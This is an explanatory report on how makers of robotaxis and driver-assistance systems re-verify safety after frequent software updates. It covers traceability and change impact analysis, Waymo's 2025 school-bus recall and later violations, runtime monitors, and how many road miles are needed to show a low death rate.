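# Human capacity to verify the safety of frequently updated autonomous systems

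## What has to be checked when an autonomous system is updated

An autonomous physical system is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do next and moves accordingly, with little or no human control from moment to moment. Examples include robotaxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots and, in a weaker sense, the driver-assistance systems in private cars. Makers keep changing the software long after the machine enters service. Each version they put into service is a release, and the move from one release to the next is an update. Many updates are now delivered over the air, which means wirelessly and without a workshop visit. With each update, the maker must decide again whether the machine is safe enough to operate.

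Most of what companies have published about this work concerns cars. If an update to a driver-assistance system has a fault, the driver may catch it, but a robotaxi has nobody on board with that job. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, classes its automated driving system as Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, defines Level 4 as a vehicle that does all the driving within restricted areas or conditions and must bring itself to a safe stop when something fails. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a licensed driver has to watch and be ready to take over. Tessie's *Version 2026.20.5.1*, a third-party copy of Tesla's release notes, includes Tesla's warning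 that the feature "does not make your vehicle autonomous".

### How the driving software is built

Engineers usually split driving into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a set of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates what each object will do next, and planning picks a path for the steering and brakes to carry out.

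*Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (Nouri, 2026), a doctoral thesis written with Volvo Cars, describes a modular approach in which many separate pieces of software share the work of driving. Some follow hand-written rules and others are trained on data, but testers can check each one against written requirements. In an end-to-end design, one trained model turns sensor data into steering and braking commands. Engineers improve it mainly by retraining it on new data, which is quicker than rewriting rules, but they cannot explicitly trace an error through the model, so the cause of a failed test is harder to find. Some newer models also produce a written explanation of each manoeuvre, though Nouri sees no strong evidence that these explanations match the logic that controls the car.

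Waymo's design lies between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes parts that are trained together as one model, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road layouts, and a separate onboard validation layer checks every path it proposes. The company has been merging its many specialised modules into fewer, larger models because, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the old arrangement became unmaintainable at scale. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, though Nouri's point about tracing errors supports part of it.

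### The terms, applied to a stopped bus

Suppose a robotaxi approaches a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. A scenario is a detailed description of such a situation, such as a car travelling at 35 mph in daylight towards a bus in the oncoming lane as a child steps out from behind the bus. The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the maker allows the system to operate, including roads, places, speeds and weather. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 has a narrow operating domain. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A bus unloading schoolchildren would be very rare there, but a robotaxi in a residential district may meet one every school day.

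A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers pair a possible failure with a scenario and rate the outcome. The car standard ISO 26262, for example, grades severity from S0 (no injury) to S3 (death). In the school bus case, the hazardous event is that the car drives on while a child crosses. The resulting safety goal might be that the car stays stopped until the bus has switched off its lights and pulled in its arm.

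Finding the possible causes takes longer. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, engineers consider what happens if each control command is missing, comes when it should not, comes too early, too late or out of order, stops too soon, or lasts too long. The concern here is that a command to hold the brakes stops too soon. The engineers then look for what could cause this, such as a missed signal light or a wrong prediction of the bus's next move.

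Verification checks whether the system meets its stated requirements. For example, testers might check that a car follows the rule "stay stopped while the arm is out" near a school bus. Validation checks whether those requirements make the system safe in real use. A car could pass every test of that rule and still be dangerous near a bus with flashing lights and a broken arm, because the rule doesn't cover that case.

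The results become evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe it in *Building a credible case for safety* as a formal explanation of how a company determines that a vehicle may go on public roads without a human driver. An update can make any of the evidence in a safety case out of date.

Four standards cover most of what has to be checked for cars, and *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025) explains how they differ. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that fails as the car nears the bus. ISO 21448 covers insufficient performance where nothing has malfunctioned, such as a camera that cannot pick out red lights against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors of AI components, such as those caused by too few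 buses in the training data. UL 4600 covers autonomous products as whole systems, along with their safety cases.

A collision that Nouri recounts shows why there is a separate standard for insufficient performance. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the lane of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran the pedestrian over, slowed, and then moved forward again, dragging the person along. Investigators found no hardware or software failure. The system had wrongly located the pedestrian at the side of the car and carried out a manoeuvre based on that error.

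### The path of a release

A change begins when engineers rewrite code or retrain a model. At Waymo, retraining starts with an automated evaluator, the Critic, which flags poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same events and trains the model on it. The Critic reviews millions of road miles a week, and tens of billions of miles in simulation. Waymo says this frees its engineers to work on the most complex cases.

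Safety engineers next carry out a change impact analysis to identify which requirements, components, tests and safety arguments the change may affect. They revisit the hazard analysis if necessary. Subject experts write or amend the requirements, each with its own pass-or-fail checks. Developers test the separate software units and then the assembled software.

After that the tests become slower and more realistic. Software-in-the-loop simulation runs the driving software in a virtual world and assumes perfect hardware. Hardware-in-the-loop tests use the real computers but keep the surroundings artificial. Track and road tests come last because, as Nouri notes, they are the most faithful but also slow, costly and hard to scale. For the bus, the simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that other road users react to the car. In a replay of recorded traffic, they behave the same whether the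 car waits or creeps forward. Test engineers choose the scenarios and judge the failures, which includes triage, the sorting of flagged results into real faults, false alarms and known issues.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) commits the company to a full readiness review before safety-relevant software updates, new areas of operation and new vehicle platforms. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether to deploy. Some cover whether staff have finished the hazard analyses, verified the requirements and resolved the known bugs. For others, analysts compare predicted collisions per million miles with a human benchmark and with earlier releases, and compare the car's reactions in staged conflicts with those of a model driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger.

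The case of the stopped bus falls mainly under compliance with the rules of the road. To check compliance, staff interpret the law, turn it into testable requirements, set minimum scores for groups of scenarios, compare violation rates with targets, and examine a sample of events individually. Favarò and colleagues omit the numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell how many missed buses Waymo would accept in a release.

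In Waymo's review, each method has an owner, who writes a report on the release and presents it. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The Board also sets the conditions and cities in which the release may drive, the miles it may cover, and the stages of the rollout. Other people, who did not develop or run the methods, write the safety case and probe it for weaknesses, and one more reviewer looks for bias. They act as independent assessors, but Waymo counts them among its internal stakeholders. In some regions, an outside authority must also approve the result.

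After approval, field safety staff monitor the fleet for problems such as regressions, which are faults in something that worked before the update. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how its driverless release of 20 August 2025 introduced one. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. As a result, a car waiting at a stopped school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive past the flashing lights.

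Waymo had deployed the release broadly by mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. That month, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee ordered a fix "outside of the normal software release cadence", and all 3,067 affected vehicles had received it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The fault led to 12 citations and no collisions.

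Violations continued after the fix. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes one on 19 December. On 12 January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while students were boarding. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana later conceded, in Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), that the patch was not a complete fix because each scenario with a bus is different.

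According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator opened a query in November 2026 into whether the remedy had been adequate, since most of the incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The causes of the later incidents have not been established, but the January case alone shows that engineers can fix the fault they found without removing the hazard, because the same hazard can have other causes.

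### How often releases come

Tesla's release notes give the clearest count of updates to driving software. Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.7* (2026) dates version 14.3.1 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to 14 April 2026, and Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026) dates version 14.3.8 to 26 August. Tessie lists five more numbered versions in between, on 23 April, 17 May, 15 June, 28 July (for Australia and New Zealand) and 1 August. That makes at least seven versions in 19 weeks, or about one every three weeks, not counting a second build of version 14.3.3 in June. The notes for all these versions open with the same items, including an upgraded training stage and a rewritten compiler, so those items don't show an outsider what changed from one version to the next.

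The public record for Waymo is less complete. Recall reports mention a driverless release of 7 November 2024 (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*), the two releases of August and November 2025, and one that reached the fleet between 16 and 29 June 2026 (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The filings date these releases because each was related to a defect, so they give a minimum number of releases but little indication of how often Waymo normally updates its software.

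Press counts of updates by brand are much higher but less informative. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports about 200 over-the-air updates in 2025 for BYD's Ocean and Dynasty cars, against 16 for Tesla in China, 8 for Toyota and 5 for Volkswagen. The BYD figure combines two series of models, and all the counts mix driver-assistance updates with updates to other functions. The first update to Dongfeng Nissan's N7, for instance, brought new apps and better voice recognition.

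More releases, more scenarios and wider operation all increase the number of checks. At Tesla's pace, a maker has about three weeks to check each release before the next one is due, unless the reviews overlap. Even a single hazard, such as a stopped school bus, can involve many scenarios. In the January case in Austin, the bus was stopped on a five-lane street while other cars drove past it. Buses' light patterns also vary, and Waymo and the school district have collected data on them together. Wider operation adds new hazards. Freeway driving exposed Waymo's cars to freeway construction zones, and the company reported to NHTSA in June 2026 that the cars could enter these zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how one of Waymo's cars encountered an impassable flood on a 40 mph road in April 2026. If a company could reuse none of its earlier results,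 doubling the number of releases, scenarios and places would require eight times as many checks.

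## Finding and limiting what a change affects

A maker can reuse earlier results only for parts of the system that a new release does not affect. Engineers find these parts through a change impact analysis, which follows recorded links from the changed item to everything that depends on it. They can also design the software so that a change affects less of it. Waymo's school-bus fault of autumn 2025 is a hard case for both approaches, because engineers changed one part of the software and an older part then began to cause violations.

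### Tracing a change

The analysis relies on records that engineers made long before the change. Nouri and colleagues' review describes how car developers write requirements at several levels. Hazards and safety goals are at the top. The next level describes what the car must do, ideally without naming a technology. Below that are the technical design and then the individual pieces of software and hardware. Engineers keep a record, called traceability, of which higher requirement each lower one helps meet and which tests check it.

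Suppose engineers replace the method a robotaxi uses to predict what other road users intend to do, as Waymo did in August 2025. They start by identifying exactly what changed, including its version and, for a trained model, its data. Then they trace its requirements up to the safety goals they support. The prediction software has requirements such as how reliably it must recognise that a vehicle is about to pull out. These support a broader requirement on the whole system, which supports a safety goal, such as staying stopped while a school bus has its arm out. The engineers also ask whether the change creates a new hazard. If it does, they have to write at least one new safety goal and set requirements to meet it at every level below.

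Engineers must also check components they have not edited. Any planning feature that uses the predictions may behave differently when the predictions change. Because safety depends on how components interact as well as on the components themselves, engineers have to analyse the whole system at each release, including hardware, even when they have changed only software, according to Nouri and colleagues.

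Engineers can trace the affected requirements to the tests they should repeat, and trace those tests to the safety case claims whose evidence may be out of date. The list of affected requirements also shows whom to contact: the owners of those requirements, the engineers who did the hazard analysis and, for some changes, an independent assessor or a certification body. The update process can also fail. Ike, a developer of automated trucks, advised engineers to analyse cases such as an incomplete update or the wrong version on a vehicle.

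*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) lists much the same steps for the driving system of Wayve, a British developer. Engineers assess a change's impact by going back to the hazard analysis and the breakdown of functions. They then repeat simulation and scenario tests before revising the requirements and the safety case. They also keep other staff informed through shared documents and dedicated meetings, which takes up those people's time as well.

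Software can follow recorded links automatically. If someone edits a safety goal, a tool can flag every requirement beneath it, and then the analyses, tests and assessments attached to those requirements. Recording the links is harder, because engineers write requirements in ordinary language, draw designs as diagrams and write programs in C++. Researchers have tried to match these with language-processing software, but Nouri and colleagues want engineers to check the results. Nothing alerts reviewers to a missing link, whereas a superfluous one leads to an unnecessary test. Under ISO 26262, the tool may also need validation if an error in it could affect a safety requirement and go undetected.

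### Why the links weaken in learned components

An engineer can often point to the lines of hand-written code that carry out a requirement, but a neural network's behaviour comes from a large set of numerical weights that training adjusts together. Retraining a model to drive better near buses can therefore also change how it drives near cyclists.

Research cited by Nouri and colleagues proposes tracing models and datasets as well as requirements, and linking safety goals to scenarios, to make problems in learned parts easier to trace. Engineers can use such links to show that the training data included school buses and that the model passed the school-bus tests, but not to identify which part of the model handles buses. After retraining, they can run the bus tests again, but the links give them no grounds to assume that untested behaviour has stayed the same.

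Wayve's end-to-end system is an extreme case. An assessor could find out what went into a release from the evidence that Chen and colleagues ask for, which includes a table tracing the requirements, change logs, a version history and a score for how well the datasets suit the operating domain. But the network has no internal boundary between prediction and planning at which an impact analysis could stop. Waymo's model does output explicit objects and road layouts, so engineers have some intermediate results to compare between releases.

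The most cautious approach is to assume that any change affects the whole system. This assumption is hard to dispute for a retrained network, but it would mean repeating every check for every release. Nouri and colleagues report that one of their sources doubts this is practical and considers the effect of updates on safety cases an open research problem. Another group has partly automated the analysis of what a change affects for learned components by linking the safety argument to a model of the operating domain. When someone changes the stated domain, the software identifies the affected evidence. This helps with documented changes, such as adding snow to the operating conditions, but much less with a shift in the weights that nobody has described.

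### Redoing the analyses and the safety case

The broadest account of how frequent releases strain this work is a review by Nouri and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology, the University of Gothenburg and Volvo Cars. They searched three research databases and Google Scholar for publications that combined automated driving, the car safety standards and rapid release. The first author judged each publication, and the second checked every included one and a sample of the excluded ones. They collected the reported difficulties and proposed solutions from 319 studies and compared them with the safety reports that developers publish voluntarily through NHTSA.

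They sorted the difficulties into 11 groups. Four are about how people organise the work: safety specialists work apart from developers, requirements change in every cycle, safety tools lag behind programming tools, and a solution in one field, such as cybersecurity, can conflict with one in another. Three are about the product: its architecture evolves more slowly than its software, testing can never cover every situation, and cars in operation meet conditions nobody anticipated. The other four are safety analysis, the safety argument, certification and change impact analysis.

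Engineers revise safety analysis documents by hand, and slowly. They typically use several methods, including fault tree analysis, which starts with a bad outcome and works down to possible causes; failure mode and effects analysis, which starts with a component's failure and works up to its consequences; and System-Theoretic Process Analysis. They often carry out each analysis separately, so the results can contradict each other, and every change to the system or new event on the road may require revisions to all of them. Slow revision delays both releases and the response to dangers the fleet has already encountered.

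The evidence for this finding is weaker than the number of studies suggests. The main source is a 2020 position paper by one practitioner, and the reviewers warn that its claims may need validation. Engineers from Scania, Magna, Einride and other companies give a similar account in *DevOps Safety* (Cassel, Beckman and colleagues). They describe much of the analysis as still manual, including deciding what a change affects. They expect lead times of many months at best and years at worst if companies simply add frequent releases to the traditional safety process. This is also a position paper, written to introduce a research project, and it contains no measurements.

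The review's one estimate of time comes from the researchers Munk and Schweizer, who say that updating a safety case can take up to two weeks after a bug fix, and longer after a new feature or a wider operating domain is added. Two weeks is most of the interval between Tesla's releases. The robotaxi developer AutoX reported that simulation and other efficient test tools let it update its software within two days. These figures come from different companies and may not cover the same work, but they suggest that updating a safety case can take longer than testing the software.

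That argument can become large. In their framework, Chen and colleagues divide the life of a self-driving vehicle into 15 stages, from gathering requirements to maintaining cars in the field. At each stage, the company must show that its people, machines, methods, materials and environment are adequate, and that it has measured the quality of the evidence for each of the five. A complete case therefore has at least 150 sub-cases, ten per stage, not counting the counterarguments that the method also requires. Chen and colleagues, one of whom is a Wayve employee, worked through only three portions of such a case for Wayve.

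One of those portions covers the people who do the testing. The evidence includes the test manager's CV and a report confirming that the manager is suitably qualified. Retraining the model would leave that evidence, and probably much else, unchanged, but somebody still has to decide which of the 150 sub-cases it does affect. Chen and colleagues kept the contents in 15 Excel worksheets and had not yet built the software to turn them into a finished diagram.

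*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish small revisions to a safety argument from large ones. A company attaches a measurable indicator and a threshold to a claim. In the paper's example, an automated truck must not drive in heavy snow, and the indicator is how often the truck fails to detect snowfall. If the rate crosses the threshold, engineers look for the cause. If the threshold rested on a poor assumption, they recalibrate it and leave the argument alone. If the argument lacks a claim or contains a wrong one, they restructure it. Occasionally the fault lies in the company's general template, which they must then correct as well. New laws, standards and incidents can also prompt a revision.

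The indicator for stopped school buses could be the share of encounters in which a car drives past the bus. The fault that Waymo found in October 2025 would have required restructuring the argument to add a claim that no other feature can release the car from its stop. Loba and colleagues illustrate their method with one small example and do not measure how much work it saves.

### The school-bus recall

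Waymo gives the following chronology in recall report 25E084, which it filed with NHTSA.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the driverless release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo has deployed the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the bus has pulled in its stop arm |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
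| October | Engineers examine a rise in such events, find the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee decides to deploy the fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 vehicles in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

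The older part of the software consisted of features that keep Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles. These features had not caused violations of this kind before August, but with the new predictions they sometimes made a car move off too soon. The car was making way for either the school bus itself or another priority vehicle, such as a public bus.

A thorough impact analysis would have traced the predictions to every feature that used them, including these. Waymo does not state in the report whether its engineers did this. They may have had no recorded link between the new method and the older features, or they may have followed the link and run tests that failed to provoke the fault. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether Waymo needed better records or better test scenarios.

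Finding the cause took most of the time. The committee made its decision 38 days after the first known event. The first cars received the fix 6 days later, after validation, and the rest of the fleet received it over another 12 days. Waymo's monitoring had caught the event of 22 September, but the company identified it as the first of its kind only after engineers understood the pattern. A single car passing a bus could have many causes, and the rise in the rate of such events led the engineers to this one.

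After the fix, clearing the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended arm. The same release included other improvements around school buses. Such a fix needs its own impact analysis. For example, a car that holds its position more firmly might block an ambulance that the older features would have let through.

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent for NHTSA on 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested, and whether it had a software fix. On 3 December the agency sent *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025), which amounts to an impact analysis in reverse, working back from incidents to changes. A company with weak traceability would struggle to answer it. For each incident, Waymo had to give the software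 version in enough detail to capture every update. It also had to list every related design change since March 2020, with the date, the reason, the versions before and after, and the vehicles concerned.

NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody can turn a count of violations into a rate.

### Violations after the fix

The Austin district's letter to Waymo in November cited 19 violations. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that five came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place to resolve the issue. But the rollout began that day and lasted until the 17th, so some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. Waymo links citations as late as 14 November to the original fault.

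That explanation does not apply to later violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January, while Blad's (2026) *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* gives 23. The district therefore recorded four or five more violations in about two months, or roughly one every two weeks, down from the average of 1.5 a week given in its November letter. The fix probably removed one cause and left others, though the counts are small and the period included school holidays.

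Some of the other causes may be older than the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded six violations between May and 11 November. The new prediction method cannot explain any that happened before 20 August. NHTSA opened its first investigation over a car that drove around a bus in Atlanta on 22 September. At the time, it already thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

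The NTSB, which can recommend changes but does not regulate, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car that received a wrong answer from a remote worker on 12 January had been the first vehicle to stop. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. In March, the investigators had not yet determined a probable cause. They were also looking at similar incidents, including one two days after the first that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

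An impact analysis has to cover more than the onboard software, because an analysis of that software alone would have missed the remote worker's part in that incident. NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include anything related to its operation, "on or off the vehicle". It asked Waymo how the company decides on changes to the remote workers' interface, and what criteria determine when a remote worker may let a car pass a stopped bus. Rewording the question on the worker's screen could affect safety as much as changing the code in the car.

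On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which replaced its first investigation and covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency wants to judge the fix and identify what caused the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

Most of the violations could have come after the fix even if they had not become more frequent, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release had been in broad use for about nine weeks when Waymo completed the fix, and almost a year then passed before the query opened. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency's filing lists eight citations from Austin but keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders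 cannot calculate a rate for either period. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which suggests an improvement, but a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened in the first known event.

### Designs that contain a change

Partitioning keeps programs that share a computer from interfering with each other. A hypervisor, for example, is software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, each with its own share of memory and processing time. If an update to the passenger screen crashes, the braking software in another partition can keep running. Engineers can then argue that an update to one partition does not invalidate their evidence for the other. Nouri and colleagues present partitioning mainly as a way to separate safety-related software from the rest.

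Partitioning would not have stopped the school-bus fault. As Waymo describes it, nothing crashed and no program overwrote another's memory. The prediction software passed its results to the planning software, as its designers intended, and a partition has to let such messages through. Both programs were also safety-related, so even a strict division between safety-related and other software would not have separated them.

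A modular safety case divides the safety argument into portions, one for each component. A contract states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees. If engineers change the inside of a component and it still meets its contract, they can leave the overall argument unchanged. Cassel and colleagues hope to use this approach to limit retesting to the components that a change affects. Nouri and colleagues say that exact, formal contracts are difficult to write, but less formal ones still help.

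In the school-bus case, a contract could have required the prediction software never to treat a bus with its stop arm out as a vehicle waiting for the road to clear. Engineers testing the new method against that contract could then have found the conflict before release. But if the contract had set only an average accuracy for predictions, the new method might well have passed, perhaps with a better score than the old one, and the modular argument would have given the engineers a reason not to look at the priority-vehicle features at all. A contract limits the effects of a change only if someone has written down the assumption that the change breaks. Writing down these assumptions is harder for a learned component, because engineers may not know which of its behaviors other software has come to rely on.

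The third design adds a runtime monitor, a small program that checks the driving system's behaviour against rules while the car is moving. The monitor can be simple enough to verify separately, even though the planner may be a large trained model that nobody can verify completely. If the planner proposes an action that breaks a rule, the monitor overrides it with a safe one, such as staying stopped. Engineers don't change the monitor when they retrain the planner, so much of the evidence that the monitor works remains valid. The monitor does use some of the car's memory and processing power.

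Here the rule would be to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its arm out. In the August fault, the car was already yielding to the bus, so it had presumably recognised the situation. A monitor with that information could have kept the car stopped, whatever caused the planner to move it. The designers would have needed to foresee only the hazard, which traffic law already describes, and not the interaction between the predictions and the priority-vehicle features. Waymo has described an onboard layer that checks every path its model proposes, but did not state in the recall report whether that layer had such a rule.

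A monitor can still fail along with the planner if they share a weakness. If both rely on the same cameras and recognition software, and that software misses the flashing lights, nothing will trigger the monitor to intervene. Nouri and colleagues similarly say that components that back each other up must not have a common cause of failure. Giving the monitor its own recognition software would reduce the problem but make the monitor larger and harder to verify.

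In the January incident, the car's software was uncertain about the bus and sent a query to a person. A monitor that accepted the person's answer would have let the car go. A monitor that overrode the answer would have kept the car stopped, but it would also hold up a car behind a broken-down bus with its arm stuck out, even after a remote worker had correctly judged that the car could pass. Designers could add an exception for broken-down buses, another for a police officer waving traffic on and another for an ambulance approaching from behind. Each exception would make the monitor depend more on the rest of the system, so a change elsewhere would be more likely to affect it.

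While the cause of a fault is unknown, a maker can also restrict where or when its cars operate. The Austin district asked Waymo to stay off the roads during school pick-up and drop-off hours until it had completed more thorough updates, and Quartz reports that Waymo refused. Waymo would have lost rides every school morning and afternoon, but the restriction would have prevented most violations at those hours, whether they came from the August release, a remote worker's mistake or a cause that NHTSA has yet to find.

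## How much road evidence survives an update

Engineers can rerun a simulation on every new release, but not the miles that earlier releases drove. A maker that counts only the current release's miles starts from zero with each update, while counting all its miles assumes that the new software is no more dangerous than the old, which is what the maker has to find out. The choice matters most for deaths, which are so rare that even a large fleet needs more than a year of driving to produce useful evidence about them.

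### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has the same small probability, p, of a fatal crash in every mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − p. For n miles it is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. To rule out a rate of p or higher with confidence C, testers drive until a car that bad would have had a chance of only 1 − C of getting so far without a failure:

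e^(−pn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / p

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the testers need to drive without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures at rate p.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this rule to self-driving cars in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. Dividing 3 by the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles without a death. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means the chance of seeing no deaths over that distance would be at most 5% if the true rate were worse than the benchmark. This is different from a 95% probability that the car is safe enough.

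At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gave for Waymo in October 2025, 275 million miles would take about 137 weeks. By June 2026 the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). That reduces the time to about 69 weeks, which is still much longer than most releases stay in service. For example, Waymo's release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks before the company began to replace it.

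The table gives the highest death rate a release could have, at 95% confidence, if nobody had died in a crash involving it.

| Time in wide use | Deaths per 100 million miles, at 2 million miles a week | Deaths per 100 million miles, at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 50 | 25 |
| 7 weeks | 21 | 11 |
| 26 weeks | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 69 weeks | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 137 weeks | 1.1 | 0.5 |

After seven weeks and 14 million miles, a record with no deaths would rule out only death rates at least about 20 times that of human drivers. Doubling the fleet halves this figure, but if the company also releases software twice as often, the figure stays the same. During a staged rollout, the miles accumulate more slowly because only some of the cars run the new release.

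The number of miles needed also depends on the benchmark. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, uses police data from the areas and years in which Waymo ran driverless cars. Outside freeways, human-driven vehicles there were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. About 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's rate is lower than that. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the roughly 50 million driverless miles the study covers, from 2021 to 2024. But a fleet with the same rate as the local human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none over that distance. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

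In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed the known methods for reducing road tests under ISO 21448. They assessed whether engineers could calculate how much road testing each method would save, what might invalidate the result, which steps were still missing, and whether testers could use the method without seeing inside the system. Several methods had potential, but all had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road tests.

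### Crashes that happen more often

Counting minor crashes gives an answer much sooner. Waymo's figures up to June 2026 include crash rates for its own cars and for human drivers on similar streets. At those rates, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have the following numbers of crashes in three weeks.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Expected in 3 weeks at the human rate | Expected in 3 weeks at Waymo's rate |
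|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 45 | 8 |
| Any airbag deployment | 1.61 | 0.29 | 19 | 3.5 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

If 45 injury crashes were expected, chance alone would hardly ever produce as few as 8. So if the whole fleet runs a release, three weeks is enough to show whether it causes fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

It is harder to tell whether a release is worse than its predecessor. Suppose the old release averaged 8 injury crashes in three weeks, and analysts raise an alarm at 14 or more, which would happen about 3% of the time even if the update changed nothing. They would have a 73% chance of raising the alarm within three weeks if the update doubled the rate of injury crashes, but only a 14% chance if it raised the rate by a quarter. A doubling in serious injuries would be almost impossible to notice, because the most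 likely count would be zero both before and after the update.

Analysts can turn to even more frequent events, such as the moments when a safety driver takes over from a test car. These are useful only if they rise and fall with serious harm. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn against using takeovers as a measure of safety in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more and be slower to step in when necessary, which can also lower the number of takeovers. A company that has to report the number also has an incentive to reduce it without making the car safer.

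More frequent events also mean more work for people. To compare robotaxis with human drivers, Teoh and colleagues had to determine which robotaxi crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and read the written account of each. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each classification, and all three discussed the rest. They excluded about a quarter of the incidents, for reasons such as a human having been at the wheel, and judged 159 of the remaining 736 to be definitely or possibly reportable. Only 64 of those 159 involved Waymo cars with no driver. The researchers call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. NHTSA has since raised its reporting threshold, which should reduce the number of trivial cases.

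### Whether old miles count for new software

A new release usually shares its sensors and much of its design with the previous one, so miles driven before an update provide some evidence about the safety of the new release. The strictest policy discards those miles, on the grounds that a clean record under a network's old weights proves nothing about the new ones. A company that followed this policy at the current pace of releases could never show from road evidence that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

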